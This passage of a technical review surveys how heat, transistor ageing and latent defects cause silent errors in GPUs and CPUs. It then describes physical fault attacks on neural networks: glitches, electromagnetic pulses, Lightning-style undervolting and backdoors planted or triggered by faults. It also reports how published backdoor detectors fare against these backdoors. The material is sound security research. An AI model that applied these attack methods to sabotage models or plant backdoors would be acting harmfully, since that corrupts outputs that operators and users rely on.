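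Processors usually get hotter as they do more work, so the researchers also tried to separate the effects of temperature and load. They used other cores to keep the processor hot while they varied the work on the core under test. More work still produced more errors when the temperature barely changed, so heat is not the whole explanation. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects* (2024), an extended version of the study, suggests that load changes the temperature and voltage at particular transistors. If so, the experiment did not completely separate temperature from load, because a sensor elsewhere on the chip could miss a small hot spot.

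The extended study also describes processors whose known errors all occurred only at fairly high temperatures. A short test on a cool machine would miss these defects. Testing every processor for a long time at high temperature would catch more of them, but the researchers warn that it would also damage the processors. They propose keeping processors cool during normal work instead.

It is unclear how far these results apply to GPUs. GPUs and CPUs have different circuits and cooling, and only 6 of the 27 CPUs showed the exponential pattern. All 27 were known to be defective, so the results do not suggest that heat makes a healthy CPU miscalculate. But the defects affected arithmetic that neural networks use. Several CPUs made errors in matrix calculations, and on one the faulty instruction multiplied and added in a single step, as a GPU does when it computes a layer. Many GPUs also run at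 50 to 85 °C, which overlaps with the range in which the CPU errors became much more frequent.

### Memory errors in GPU fleets

Field data on GPUs mostly cover memory errors that ECC caught, because these are logged. They can show whether heat causes memory faults, but not whether it causes silent arithmetic errors.

Early studies used Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 18,688 NVIDIA K20X GPUs. Nie, Tiwari and colleagues analysed its errors from February to June 2015 in *A Large-Scale Study of Soft-Errors on GPUs in the Field* (2016). The GPU driver retires a page of memory after a double-bit error or two single-bit errors on the same page. In the five minutes before a page was retired, only about a quarter of the GPU temperature readings were below 35 °C, compared with half for GPUs chosen at random. But the affected GPUs were about as warm as others in the same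 cage, a group of 32 nodes in a cabinet.

The first comparison suggests that heat matters, but randomly chosen GPUs may differ in workload as well as temperature. The second seems to suggest that heat doesn't matter. GPUs in the same cage are more alike, but they are also about equally warm, so comparing them can't show much about the effect of heat.

The evidence on double-bit errors was similarly mixed. GPUs averaged 33.3 °C in the five minutes before such an error, almost the same as neighbouring GPUs (33.1 °C) and randomly chosen ones (33.4 °C). Yet these errors were more common in the upper cages, which were typically hotter. Nie and colleagues concluded that temperature may have an effect, but that the result depends heavily on which GPUs one compares.

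A later analysis, *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, covered more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation. It found that a GPU's reliability depended on how well it could shed heat, which in turn depended on details of the cooling system and job scheduling. Because the analysis measured how long GPUs last, its evidence is mainly about wear.

Using a server's position in a rack as a substitute for its temperature can mislead, as can pooling data from different sites. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, El-Sayed and colleagues found a difference of 4 °C between the top and bottom of the rack in one system, but no clear increase in memory-related outages at the hotter end. At Google, uncorrectable memory errors seemed to fall with temperature in one server model and rise in another. When the researchers separated the data centres, most of the trend disappeared in the first model. In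 the second, a single data centre that ran hot and had high error rates at all temperatures had distorted the result. The researchers also cite earlier work in which correctable errors rose with temperature, but the trend disappeared once the analysis controlled for how heavily the machines were used.

Summit, Titan's successor, provided a better test because it recorded the power and temperature of its GPUs every second. In *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, Oles, Schmedding and colleagues (2024) studied 27,756 V100 GPUs with HBM2 memory from January 2020 to May 2022. They found 295 double-bit errors, on only 112 GPUs. They excluded errors that followed another on the same GPU within five days, and errors on GPUs that the current job wasn't using. They then compared the remaining 94 with about 22,000 randomly chosen moments of normal work.

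The researchers compared 90 measures of power and temperature. With so many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance, so they also applied a stricter test. Only the range of the GPU's power consumption over the previous 15 minutes passed it, and this range was 33 W wider before an error. The range of memory temperature differed by less than 1.5 °C. Some temperature measures, such as the highest core temperature in the previous hour, were significantly higher before errors only under the weaker test.

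Summit's cooling system also provided something close to a natural experiment, because coolant reaches the GPUs in each node in a fixed order, making some positions consistently warmer than others. The number of independent errors didn't differ significantly between positions. The two central positions had fewer errors overall because they had fewer runs of repeated errors, a difference that neither temperature nor workload explained.

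Oles and colleagues conclude that sudden changes in power are linked to memory errors and that the weaker link with temperature is probably a by-product. This fits the data, but 94 errors are too few to exclude a modest effect of heat. Liquid cooling kept most GPUs cool, so there was little data from very hot memory. It is also uncertain when the errors occurred, because ECC detects an error only when a program reads the damaged data, which may be tens of minutes after the bits flipped.

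A single temperature reading may not show the full effect of heat inside an HBM stack, where the bottom chips have more difficulty shedding heat. In *Removing Obstacles before Breaking Through the Memory Wall*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined HBM2 errors from about 15,000 accelerators in nineteen data centres. Errors affected the lower group of chips in a stack 20 percent more often than the upper group. Wu and colleagues suspect poor heat dissipation, but a chip's position in the stack may affect its reliability in other ways.

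### Could an attacker use heat?

The Alibaba results suggest one way to use heat for sabotage. If a defective core makes errors only when its neighbours are busy, one customer's program could raise the error rate of another's on the same server without access to its data. GPUs in a server can also share cooling. But the attacker would need a victim whose chip had a heat-sensitive defect, and could not choose which number was corrupted. Throttling would also limit the chip's temperature. Someone who controlled the cooling system could heat many machines at once, but would face the same limits and would probably set off temperature alarms.

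Heat might be more useful to an attacker in combination with Rowhammer, which flips bits in one row of memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing nearby rows. A hot cell leaks charge faster, so it might take fewer accesses to flip it. But the disturbance from nearby rows can also change with temperature, and it may not grow stronger in every cell. If the memory refreshes more often when hot, the attacker also has less time to flip a bit before the cell's charge is restored; doubling the refresh rate halves the number of accesses that fit between refreshes. Hotter memory is therefore not necessarily easier to attack, and the net effect may differ between HBM, GDDR and ordinary server memory.

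None of the GPU studies described here shows that a change in temperature alone can alter a network's activations. The fleet studies compared temperatures that arose during normal work and counted memory errors, not wrong activations. A direct experiment would run the same network on the same inputs at several coolant temperatures, with the clock and voltage fixed, and compare the activations bit by bit. The order in which the GPU adds partial sums would also have to be fixed, so that rounding differences weren't mistaken for faults. A healthy GPU at its factory settings would probably show no difference, so GPUs with known silent defects, such as those that Zheng and colleagues collected from ByteDance's clusters, would be better candidates.

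## Ageing and latent defects

Heat speeds up the wear that slows a chip's transistors and weakens its wires over months and years. This wear can use up the timing margin that keeps a circuit correct, even if the voltage and clock speed stay the same.

### How chips wear

Bias temperature instability (BTI) damages a transistor while it is switched on. The gate voltage creates a strong electric field across a very thin insulating layer. Over time, the field breaks chemical bonds and traps charge there, which raises the threshold voltage $V_{th}$. High voltage and heat speed this up. Some of the damage reverses when the transistor switches off, so a transistor that stays on for long periods ages faster than one that is often off.

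Hot-carrier injection happens mainly while a transistor is switching, so it damages busy circuits most. Electrons speed up as they cross the transistor, and a few gain enough energy to damage its insulating layer. "Hot" refers to the energy of the electrons, not the temperature of the chip.

Electromigration affects the wires. Electrons flowing through a narrow wire push metal atoms along until a gap opens in one place or metal piles up in another. As the wire thins, its resistance rises and signals take longer to pass. Engineers estimate its median lifetime with Black's equation:

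$$t_{50} = C\,J^{-n}\,e^{E/kT}$$

Here $J$ is the current per unit of cross-sectional area, $C$ and $n$ are constants for the type of wire, and the last factor is the same temperature term as in the Arrhenius equation. With $n = 2$, a typical value, doubling the current cuts the wire's expected life to a quarter.

The drift in threshold voltage roughly follows a power law:

$$\Delta V_{th} = A\,t^{p}$$

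The factor $A$ grows with voltage and temperature. For BTI, $p$ is often about 1/6, so the drift is fast at first and then slows down. A transistor that drifts by 30 mV in five years drifts half that far in the first month, and the next five years add only about 4 mV.

With the same illustrative constants as before, a rise in $V_{th}$ from 0.35 V to 0.38 V at a supply of 1.0 V multiplies the delay by

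$$\left(\frac{1.0 - 0.35}{1.0 - 0.38}\right)^{1.3} \approx 1.06$$

The RTX 3090's clock allowed 505 picoseconds. A path that needs 480 picoseconds when new needs 510 after the drift, which is too slow. A path that starts at 470 slows to 500 and normally still finishes in time, but a voltage droop of about 0.01 V would make it late. This second path fails only occasionally, when a droop coincides with data that use the whole path.

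A healthy GPU should have enough slack to absorb this drift. Restoring the original speed would take about 0.06 V more, which is less than the guardband on the older NVIDIA cards, although droops and heat use up part of that margin. Undervolted cards are more exposed. At 0.806 V, the same drift adds 9 percent to the delay, so a setting that passed every test on a new card may later become unsafe.

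### Defects that testing misses

Some chips are faulty from the start. A badly formed connection can pass the factory's tests if none of them uses it with data that would expose the fault. Ordinary variation in manufacturing can also leave a circuit slower than intended without breaking anything. Engineers call such a circuit marginal if it works under most conditions but fails under particular combinations of data, voltage and heat. A latent defect is one that has not yet had any effect.

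In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), Dixit, Boyle and colleagues explain why testing misses some defects. A chip manufacturer tests millions of devices, so any extra time per device slows production. The company that assembles the racks tests them for a few days to a week, and the data centre then tests them for a few hours to two days. Historically, testing stopped there. But a defective processor might correctly give 15 for 3 times 5 and still give 10 for 3 times 4, and there are far too many combinations of numbers and operating conditions to test them all.

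*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent GPU error that affected only certain data types and did not recur reliably. Engineers needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the faulty machines. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), training can also activate latent defects in marginal hardware that would probably pass the manufacturer's stress screening.

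Ageing and a latent defect can also cause an error together. A marginal circuit has little slack, so it may start to fail after a drift that its neighbours tolerate. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most silent errors in large training runs to latent defects that appear either under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's life. It doesn't give the share that needed wear to appear.

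### Why field records rarely show the cause

The most direct evidence of ageing in the field comes from one device at Meta. Dixit and colleagues ran the same calculation on it once a day. The device gave the right answer for six months and then failed, which they took as a sign of degradation.

A GPU that first fails after passing 180 daily tests may have aged, but it may also have had the defect all along. A device that had always failed one run in 200 would still have about a 40 percent chance of passing all 180 tests. Repeated failures after the first would be much stronger evidence of wear.

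Fleet records show when someone noticed an error, not when the defect arose. A new test, a heavier workload or a hot summer can expose an old defect.

Operators also have little reason to investigate. When a training job fails at ByteDance and the system can't identify the faulty machine, it removes a whole group of suspected machines, including some healthy ones. Wan and colleagues chose this approach because thousands of GPUs would otherwise sit idle during the search. The job restarts quickly, but there is no record of what was wrong.

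Even careful testing usually identifies only the defective chip, not the faulty circuit inside it. In *Veritas*, Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues (2025) combined six years of tests on hundreds of thousands of Meta's CPUs with simulations of faulty arithmetic circuits. They needed the simulations partly because the test data arrive late and don't show which circuit is at fault. They simulated permanent faults, which they describe as a pessimistic assumption because many real defects come and go.

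### Memory errors on the H100 and A100

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) compared reported memory errors in two generations of NVIDIA GPU in the Delta supercomputer. In this comparison, an uncorrectable error is either a double-bit error or repeated single-bit errors at the same location.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| GPU-hours | 9.6 million | 2.1 million |
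| Memory per GPU | 40 GB | 96 GB |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| GPU-hours per error | 283,271 | 88,768 |
| Gigabyte-hours per error | 11.3 million | 8.5 million |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |

An H100 had one of these errors about once in ten years of operation, 3.2 times as often as an A100. Most of the difference comes from the H100's larger memory. Per gigabyte, its time between errors was only 24 percent shorter, and chance could explain that gap because the two error counts were just 34 and 24. Cui and colleagues suggest that a lower signalling voltage and poorer heat dissipation may also contribute, but they tested neither.

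The comparison provides little evidence about ageing. The H100s were the newer GPUs, with less than five months of records, so early failures may have raised their error rate. The memory detected all of these errors, so they were not silent. The H100s did better in other respects. For example, the processor that manages each GPU caused 3,857 logged errors on the A100s and only three on the H100s. The H100s were part of a combined CPU and GPU module, and might have behaved differently as separate cards.

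Results from one machine may not apply to another. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) covers 10,693 A100-generation GPUs in three supercomputers, over 67.77 million GPU-hours. The rate of double-bit errors was more than 2,500 times higher on one of these supercomputers, Polaris, than on another, Delta.

That ratio exaggerates the difference, because errors come in bursts. Polaris logged 39,837 double-bit errors, 39,144 of them on one day. If each burst counts as one event, Polaris had 44 events and Delta had two, and the rate per GPU-hour differed only about elevenfold. The elevenfold figure is uncertain because Delta had so few events, but it is still larger than the difference between the A100 and the H100.

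### How often silent errors appear in large training runs

Large training runs are the main public source of figures on silent errors in AI chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a language model with 405 billion parameters, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. Meta attributed six of them (1.4 percent) to silent data corruption, or one every nine days and one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and GPU main memory caused 72.

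The report describes silent data corruption as a suspected hardware issue, so some of the six cases may be unconfirmed. The count also leaves out errors that didn't stop the run, such as a wrong activation that left the training looking normal, so the true number of silent errors could be much higher.

Google's figure, often cited beside Meta's, is an expectation rather than a count. In *Gemini* (2023), Google wrote that silent errors were extremely rare, but that at its scale of training it expected them to affect a run "every week or two". Later papers report this as an observation. Altenbernd and colleagues, for example, write that Gemini models encountered such disruptions about every one to two weeks. The figure also concerns TPUs, Google's own AI chips, so it isn't evidence about GPUs.

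A newer Google report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), measured how often hardware corrupted steps in a training run, also on TPUs. The system immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, which is about one corrupted step in 6,700 overall. One defective chip can corrupt several steps before anyone removes it, so the number of defective chips may be much smaller. The true number of corrupted steps may also be higher, because the system repeated only steps that looked suspicious.

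Silent errors are hard to count from their symptoms. Over three months and 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues recorded 148 incidents in which a NaN appeared, 0.3 percent of all incidents. A NaN can come from a hardware error, bad data or a programming mistake. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced three of four NaN incidents to infrastructure and one to the user's code. The count would also miss corruption that produces a wrong but ordinary number.

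These rates are also hard to reconcile with the estimate of one defective device per thousand, which counts defective devices rather than their errors. The published evidence for the estimate comes mainly from CPUs, and Chatzopoulos and colleagues note that no public data show how often programs in large fleets produce corrupted results. If the estimate also held for H100s, about 16 of the GPUs in Meta's training run would have been defective. There could still have been only six interruptions if some of those GPUs made no errors during the run, or if nobody noticed their errors. Meta may also have removed some of the defective GPUs before training began.

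### Do errors become more common with age?

Reliability engineers often describe a product's failure rate with a bathtub curve. The rate starts high while weak units fail, stays low for a long time, then rises as the remaining units wear out.

Delta's GPUs showed the early part of this curve. The machine logged a serious GPU error about every nine minutes during testing, before it entered service, and averaged one every 1.4 hours afterwards. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, an earlier analysis of Delta, found that a single GPU produced 99 percent of more than 38,000 errors of one type, mostly during testing. Replacing a few bad units can therefore greatly lower a fleet's error rate.

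Cui and colleagues found no clear trend in the years that followed, and so no sign of wear, but two and a half years may be too short for wear to show. Most of the A100 errors they counted were of a type that software bugs can also cause, which could hide a gradual change in the hardware.

The memory errors don't suggest steady wear. Zhu and colleagues found that most affected GPUs on Delta had single-bit errors for only one to three weeks, and none had them throughout the year. A worn part would normally keep failing or get worse. However, these GPUs can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, so repairs may have stopped some of the errors.

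*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* describes a clear case of GPUs failing with age. A wave of failures began in 2016, four years after the machine entered service, and the paper traces it to silver sulphide corrosion in a resistor on the circuit board rather than to the chip. GPUs that did more work also failed sooner, but the study does not show whether any of them produced wrong results before failing.

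Comparisons between old and new GPUs can also mislead because operators remove GPUs that fail. The old ones still in service are therefore the more reliable ones, which could make age look harmless even if every GPU was getting worse.

None of these studies followed a healthy GPU until wear made its activations wrong. Altenbernd and colleagues name ageing components as a cause of silent errors, but they used software to insert the errors in their experiments. The 23 defective ByteDance GPUs described earlier produced silent errors, though not necessarily because of wear. Ageing is therefore a plausible cause of wrong activations in GPUs, but the field evidence for it is indirect.

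Researchers could test this directly by measuring the lowest safe voltage of several new GPUs, ageing some of them at high voltage and temperature, and then measuring it again at the original temperature. With the constants used here, a 30 mV drift in $V_{th}$ should raise the lowest safe voltage by about 50 mV. Running the same network on the same inputs at factory settings before and after ageing would show whether any activations had changed.

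### Malicious ageing

An attacker could try to speed up wear. BTI is worst in transistors that stay on for a long time, so a program that keeps a circuit's inputs in a harmful pattern would age it faster than ordinary work does. Security researchers have proposed such attacks on processor cores, but their evidence comes mainly from circuit simulations. The GPU fleet studies described here don't report any.

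Under the power law, an attacker who raises $A$ reaches a given drift much sooner but increases the total drift only in proportion to $A$. If the program raised $A$ by half and $p$ were 1/6, a drift that normally takes five years would take a little over five months, because $1.5^6$ is about 11. After five years, though, the total drift would be 45 mV instead of 30 mV. A drift of 45 mV adds about 10 percent to the delay at 1.0 V, which the guardband of a healthy GPU might still cover.

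The attacker would also need to use the same GPU for months and would not know which of its circuits had the least slack. Any errors would come later, at times the attacker could not choose, and might affect someone other than the intended victim. Raising the supply voltage would speed up the damage considerably, but an attacker who controlled the voltage could lower it instead and cause errors at once.

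## Faults aimed at activations during computation

An attacker who controls a GPU's voltage or clock can cause faults at chosen moments instead of waiting for heat or wear to cause them. Some methods also let the attacker choose which layer the fault hits and what wrong value it produces. This control matters because well-trained networks tolerate most random faults. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey that covers attacks on GPUs, contrasts such networks with encryption, where fault attacks are highly effective. In encryption, a single wrong intermediate result can reveal a secret key.

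*Derailed*, by Ordoñez and Yang, shows how much the timing of a disturbance matters. On their FPGA, the image classifier InceptionV1 took about 3.7 milliseconds per image, including about 19 microseconds for its last layer. A very short disturbance at a random moment would hit that layer about once in 200 attempts. An attacker who knows the timing can aim for it on every attempt.

An error in an early layer can disappear at many points before the output. ReLU may remove it, and pooling, which merges neighbouring values into one, may dilute it. The last layer outputs the class scores, so little can absorb an error there. The direction of the error also matters, because raising the score of any class but the top-scoring one can change the prediction, while lowering it cannot.

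As with accidental errors in arithmetic, ECC does not catch these faults.

### Access and precision

How precisely an attacker can aim a fault depends mostly on their access to the hardware. The prices in the table are rough estimates from *SoK*, a survey of fault attacks by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), who collected them from shops and published experiments.

| Access the attacker needs | Method | Precision | Equipment cost |
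|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the host's software | Voltage or clock settings outside the safe range | Whole chip, aimed by timing | None |
| Contact with the circuit board | Voltage or clock glitch | Whole chip, aimed by timing | $50–600 |
| A probe close to the chip | Electromagnetic pulse | One area of the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 |
| The bare chip, without its packaging | Laser | Single bits | $500 to over $50,000 |

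A glitch is a very short change in the supply voltage or the clock signal. Liu and colleagues report that voltage and clock glitches cause the same faults, because both leave circuits too little time to finish. An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil mainly disturbs the part of the chip beneath it.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) describes an attack on AMD processors that uses physical access to the board. An attacker can reach the wires that control the voltage regulator, which is a separate component on the board. The attackers used the regulator to disturb a small security processor inside the main chip, which let them decrypt the memory of protected virtual machines. Once they had found suitable settings for a processor, further attempts needed no manual work. The target was a CPU, and *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* leaves open whether the same approach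 would work on the regulator of a GPU card.

An attacker who shares a chip with the victim can also cause faults. Ordoñez and Yang describe DeepStrike, an earlier attack on cloud FPGAs in which the attacker's circuits draw so much power that the voltage dips in the victim's circuits too. The attack lowered a network's accuracy by up to 14 percent. A GPU customer can't build circuits, but can run programs that change the load abruptly. On a healthy GPU at factory settings, the guardband should cover the resulting voltage dips, and none of the works described here demonstrates such an attack on a GPU.

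### Lightning

A GPU adjusts its voltage and clock frequency to its workload, and software on the host (the server that manages the GPU) can change these settings through the driver. *Lightning* (2021) tested whether an attacker could exploit this against four image networks on three NVIDIA GPUs. While a network was running, the attack briefly set a voltage too low for the clock frequency, so some circuits did not finish their work within the clock cycle.

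Uncontrolled faults reduced accuracy by only 1.9 to 6.8 percentage points, so the researchers searched each network for "sensitive targets", the feature-map elements whose corruption most affects the network's answer. They then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best settings found so far, to tune the faults to hit those elements. These targeted faults reduced accuracy by 64.5 points on average. *Lightning*, the journal version of the work (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), reports an average reduction of 69.1 percent.

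In another test, the attacker tried to make the network give a particular wrong answer. The attack succeeded 67.9 percent of the time on LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the other nine digits, about 11 percent would have matched the attacker's choice.

Lightning's aimed faults had a larger effect than undervolting did for Omidi and colleagues, whose RTX 3090 lost hardly any accuracy at its lowest stable voltage. That voltage had to be high enough for a whole training run to finish. A brief dip can probably go lower, because fewer instructions run while the voltage is too low and a crash is less likely. Much of the difference seems to come from aiming, since Lightning's uncontrolled faults also had only a mild effect.

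The hardware does not detect these faults, but an operator who measures accuracy would almost certainly notice a classifier's accuracy falling by 64.5 points. The targeted attack is more worrying because an attacker could use it on a few chosen inputs and leave the rest alone. However, the evidence for it comes from one tiny network with ten output classes.

Lightning also assumes that the attacker controls the host. On an ordinary server, someone with that control has much easier options, such as replacing the model or editing its answers. The attack makes more sense against confidential computing, in which hardware protects a customer's program and data even from the company that runs the server. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, many research designs for GPUs leave the software that controls voltage and frequency outside the protected part. The host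 then can't read or alter the customer's data, but it can still cause arithmetic errors.

Ordoñez and Yang class Lightning as a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs complete knowledge of the model to find its sensitive elements. But a customer who uses confidential computing may well be hiding the model from the host, so the attack would work best on a model with public weights or one the attacker already has.

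Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli had earlier developed a similar attack, called overdrive. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* describes their first version as sending out-of-specification settings from the host to the GPU and causing random faults in the running program. In *Overdrive Fault Attacks on GPUs* (2021), they improved the timing and made an image network misclassify. Their attack needs the same control of the host as Lightning, but Lightning also searches for sensitive elements. The 2021 paper is only two pages long, so most of the detailed evidence comes from Lightning. Still, two separate teams have used power settings to make GPUs misclassify images.

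### Skipped instructions in microcontrollers

Researchers have tested physical attacks mostly on chips much simpler than GPUs. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 earlier attacks on embedded networks, which run inside devices such as sensors and appliances. Twelve were on microcontrollers (small, cheap processors), four on FPGAs and one on a plug-in AI accelerator. Fifteen aimed to cause misclassification and two to copy the model.

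Many of these attacks make the processor skip an instruction. According to Hommes and colleagues, Breier and colleagues did this in 2018 by firing a laser at the 8-bit chip of an Arduino hobby board while it computed an activation function. Hou and colleagues continued the work in two later papers. With the activation function ReLU, skipping a single jump instruction could make a neuron output zero whatever its input, while with sigmoid, a skipped step changed the output substantially.

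The fault corrupts an activation directly, so the error does not have to spread from another part of the chip. But the attack needed 5 to 15 faults to work, and it was less effective on networks with more neurons. It would probably be less effective still on a large model, where silencing one neuron among thousands will rarely change the answer.

An attacker can use electromagnetic pulses without opening the chip. Hommes and colleagues report that Gaine and colleagues (2023) could end a convolution loop early with one pulse, leaving part of a layer uncomputed. Hommes and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Bhasin and Picek targeted Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a commercial AI accelerator. About 21 percent of the pulses succeeded, although Bhasin and Picek treated the device as a black box.

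Number formats also affect the outcome here. In 2026, Breier and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and, as Hommes and colleagues summarise it, found 8-bit integers more resistant to a single fault than floating-point numbers. In the timing simulations by Xie and colleagues, described earlier, integers were less resistant, because late carries mostly corrupted the high bits of large integer totals. The two results probably differ because the pulses hit numbers in memory, where a stored 8-bit integer can't leave the range from −128 to 127, but one flipped exponent bit can make a floating-point number extremely large.

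### Glitches near the end of the network

Ordoñez and Yang glitched the clock of an AI accelerator built on an FPGA while it ran three networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They first tried single 4-nanosecond glitches at points throughout the calculation. The most damaging glitches came during the last layer and cut accuracy to 20 percent on InceptionV1, 15 percent on MobileNetV2 and 10 percent on ResNet50.

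The accelerator computes the scores of the last layer in order, up to 16 classes at a time, so the timing of a glitch determines which classes it affects. With a 20-nanosecond glitch, 93 percent of images on ResNet50, 92 percent on MobileNetV2 and 81 percent on InceptionV1 ended up in the targeted group of classes. An even spread over all classes would have put 1.6 percent there.

Good timing also greatly reduces how much disturbance an attacker needs. Ordoñez and Yang cite an earlier attack, also on an FPGA, that had to disturb the computation for 10 percent of its running time to produce wrong results for 98 percent of images. Their own attack disturbed ten clock cycles, and they didn't need to know the model's structure or weights.

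*Precision Strike* (Malik, Aydin and Aysu, 2025) describes an attack on the simple circuit that, after the last layer, compares the network's scores and picks the highest. A single clock glitch during the comparison made the circuit skip a chosen class, with a success rate of 80 to 87 percent. The scores stayed correct, so a check on the activations would have missed the attack. Malik and colleagues call the attack targeted, but Hommes and colleagues point out that the attacker chooses only which answer to suppress, not which one replaces it.

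The last layers may not always be the most vulnerable. Hommes and colleagues cite work by Etim and Szefer (2025), who glitched the voltage of a microcontroller and found more misclassifications when they targeted early layers. Their network corrects readings from a quantum computer rather than classifying images. An early error can spread to more activations, but it also passes through more layers that could remove it, and which effect is larger probably depends on the network. In a deep image classifier with many ReLU and pooling layers, the late layers are likely to be the better target.

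Many of these experiments also give the attacker help that a real device wouldn't. The accelerator that Ordoñez and Yang used sends out a signal when it starts processing an image, and they built the glitching circuit into the same chip. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, modified the software on their microcontroller to send a signal around the function they wanted to target. They acknowledge that an unmodified device would not offer such precise synchronisation. A real attacker would have to work out the timing from observable signs such as power consumption or network traffic, and practise on an identical device first.

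### A fault as the trigger of a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an answer the attacker chose when a trigger appears. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, such as a small mark on an image. Hommes and colleagues' backdoor instead activates only when a physical fault changes one element of a feature map inside the network to a value the model has learned to react to.

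Before anyone installs the model, the attacker has to plant the backdoor by tampering with the training data or editing the weights. Later, the attacker has to get close enough to the device to cause the fault.

Hommes and colleagues tested the attack on a Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller, using small 8-bit networks that classify handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. The digit models with backdoors planted during training still classified about 99.4 percent of ordinary images correctly, and one with edited weights classified 97.4 percent. When the fault produced the intended value, the models chose the attacker's class for every test image. The same kind of fault did not measurably affect the accuracy of a normal model. Whether an error changes a network's output therefore depends on the weights as well as the error, and an attacker who can change the weights can make the network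 vulnerable to a particular error.

Producing the right fault was harder. Electromagnetic pulses produced it in 6 to 34 percent of attempts, depending on the code they hit, and voltage glitches in 32 to 100 percent. Liu and colleagues report 1.4 percent for voltage and clock glitches on a different target, so the success rate on one device is weak evidence of the rate on another.

When Hommes and colleagues aimed at the chip's optimised multiply-and-add instruction, 13 percent of the pulses worked. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

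$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^n$$

which gives 75 percent for ten attempts. They observed 76 percent. Repetition would help against a camera that classifies the same scene many times a second, but not against a system that processes each input once.

They also ran four published backdoor detectors on the tampered models. The table shows how many of them found the backdoor.

| Location of the trigger | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
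|---|---|---|
| A pixel of the input image | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Feature map of the first layer | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Feature map of the second layer | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Most of these detectors rely on a trigger in the input, but this attack leaves the input unchanged. Hommes and colleagues adapted one detector to also cause the fault during its tests. It then found the backdoor almost every time, but it also rejected nearly all the ordinary images it tested. The researchers expect that a better-balanced detector is possible. Its users would still need to know roughly which fault to test for, and a large model has a vast number of activations that could be targeted.

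### Faults that plant a backdoor

An attacker can also use faults during training to create a backdoor in a network. In FooBaR, an attack that Breier and colleagues proposed, faults hold some ReLU outputs at a fixed value while the network trains on examples of one class. The network learns to associate the resulting pattern of activations with that class. After training, the attacker designs an input that produces the same pattern without any fault, and the network assigns this input to the class.

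*DeepBaR* (2024) extends the idea to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a new purpose. It covers larger image networks, including VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. In one set of examples, specially altered versions of unrelated pictures were all classified as a great grey owl. The attack relies on skipped instructions, which a voltage or clock glitch can cause.

This attacker needs access to the hardware only during training, and can then exploit the finished model from anywhere by sending it an image. However, the faults presumably have to hit the same activations repeatedly during training, whereas Hommes and colleagues' attack has to succeed only once. A company that trains its models on its own guarded machines is therefore a difficult target. One that sends a model to an outside service for fine-tuning is more exposed, although a dishonest service could alter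 the training data instead of inducing faults.

Slooff and colleagues compared faults during learning with faults during use in Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each situation. In their neural-network version, faults during use changed the selected action but not the stored weights, while faults during learning could corrupt the weights. They also tested a simulated traffic-light controller that stores its learned values in a table. Injecting a single infinite value during learning increased vehicles' total waiting time 148-fold, although it corrupted less than 4 percent of the table.

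### What carries over to data-centre GPUs

Lightning and overdrive are the only attacks described here that researchers carried out on GPUs. The others show what can happen if an attacker corrupts a suitable activation, but corrupting one is much harder on a data-centre GPU.

One difference between the microcontroller and the GPU is clock speed. Hommes and colleagues ran their microcontroller at 32 MHz for the electromagnetic tests, so each clock cycle lasted 31 nanoseconds. The RTX 3090 in Omidi and colleagues' experiments had a cycle of about half a nanosecond, so an attacker trying to hit one particular cycle would have to be about 60 times more precise.

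Parallelism is probably a greater obstacle. A simple microcontroller executes roughly one instruction at a time, so skipping one has a limited and repeatable effect. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, and a single instruction normally controls 32 threads. A voltage glitch reaches all the units on the same supply at once, so it could easily corrupt many activations or crash the program when the attacker wants to change only one value.

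Shared scheduling also makes targeted faults less predictable. Serving software often combines several users' requests in one matrix, so a fault meant for one user's answer might damage another's. A cloud operator's scheduler may also assign the next job to a different GPU. Because the slowest circuits differ from chip to chip, an attacker who has tuned a voltage fault on one GPU would probably have to retune it for another.

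An attacker who controls the host can overcome some of these obstacles, because the host chooses the GPU and launches the programs that run on it. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* reports that work on Telekine, a defence against timing leaks, showed that an attacker could accurately classify a victim's images just from how long the GPU programs took. A network's layers run in a predictable order, so finding the right layer is probably easier than finding the right element within it.

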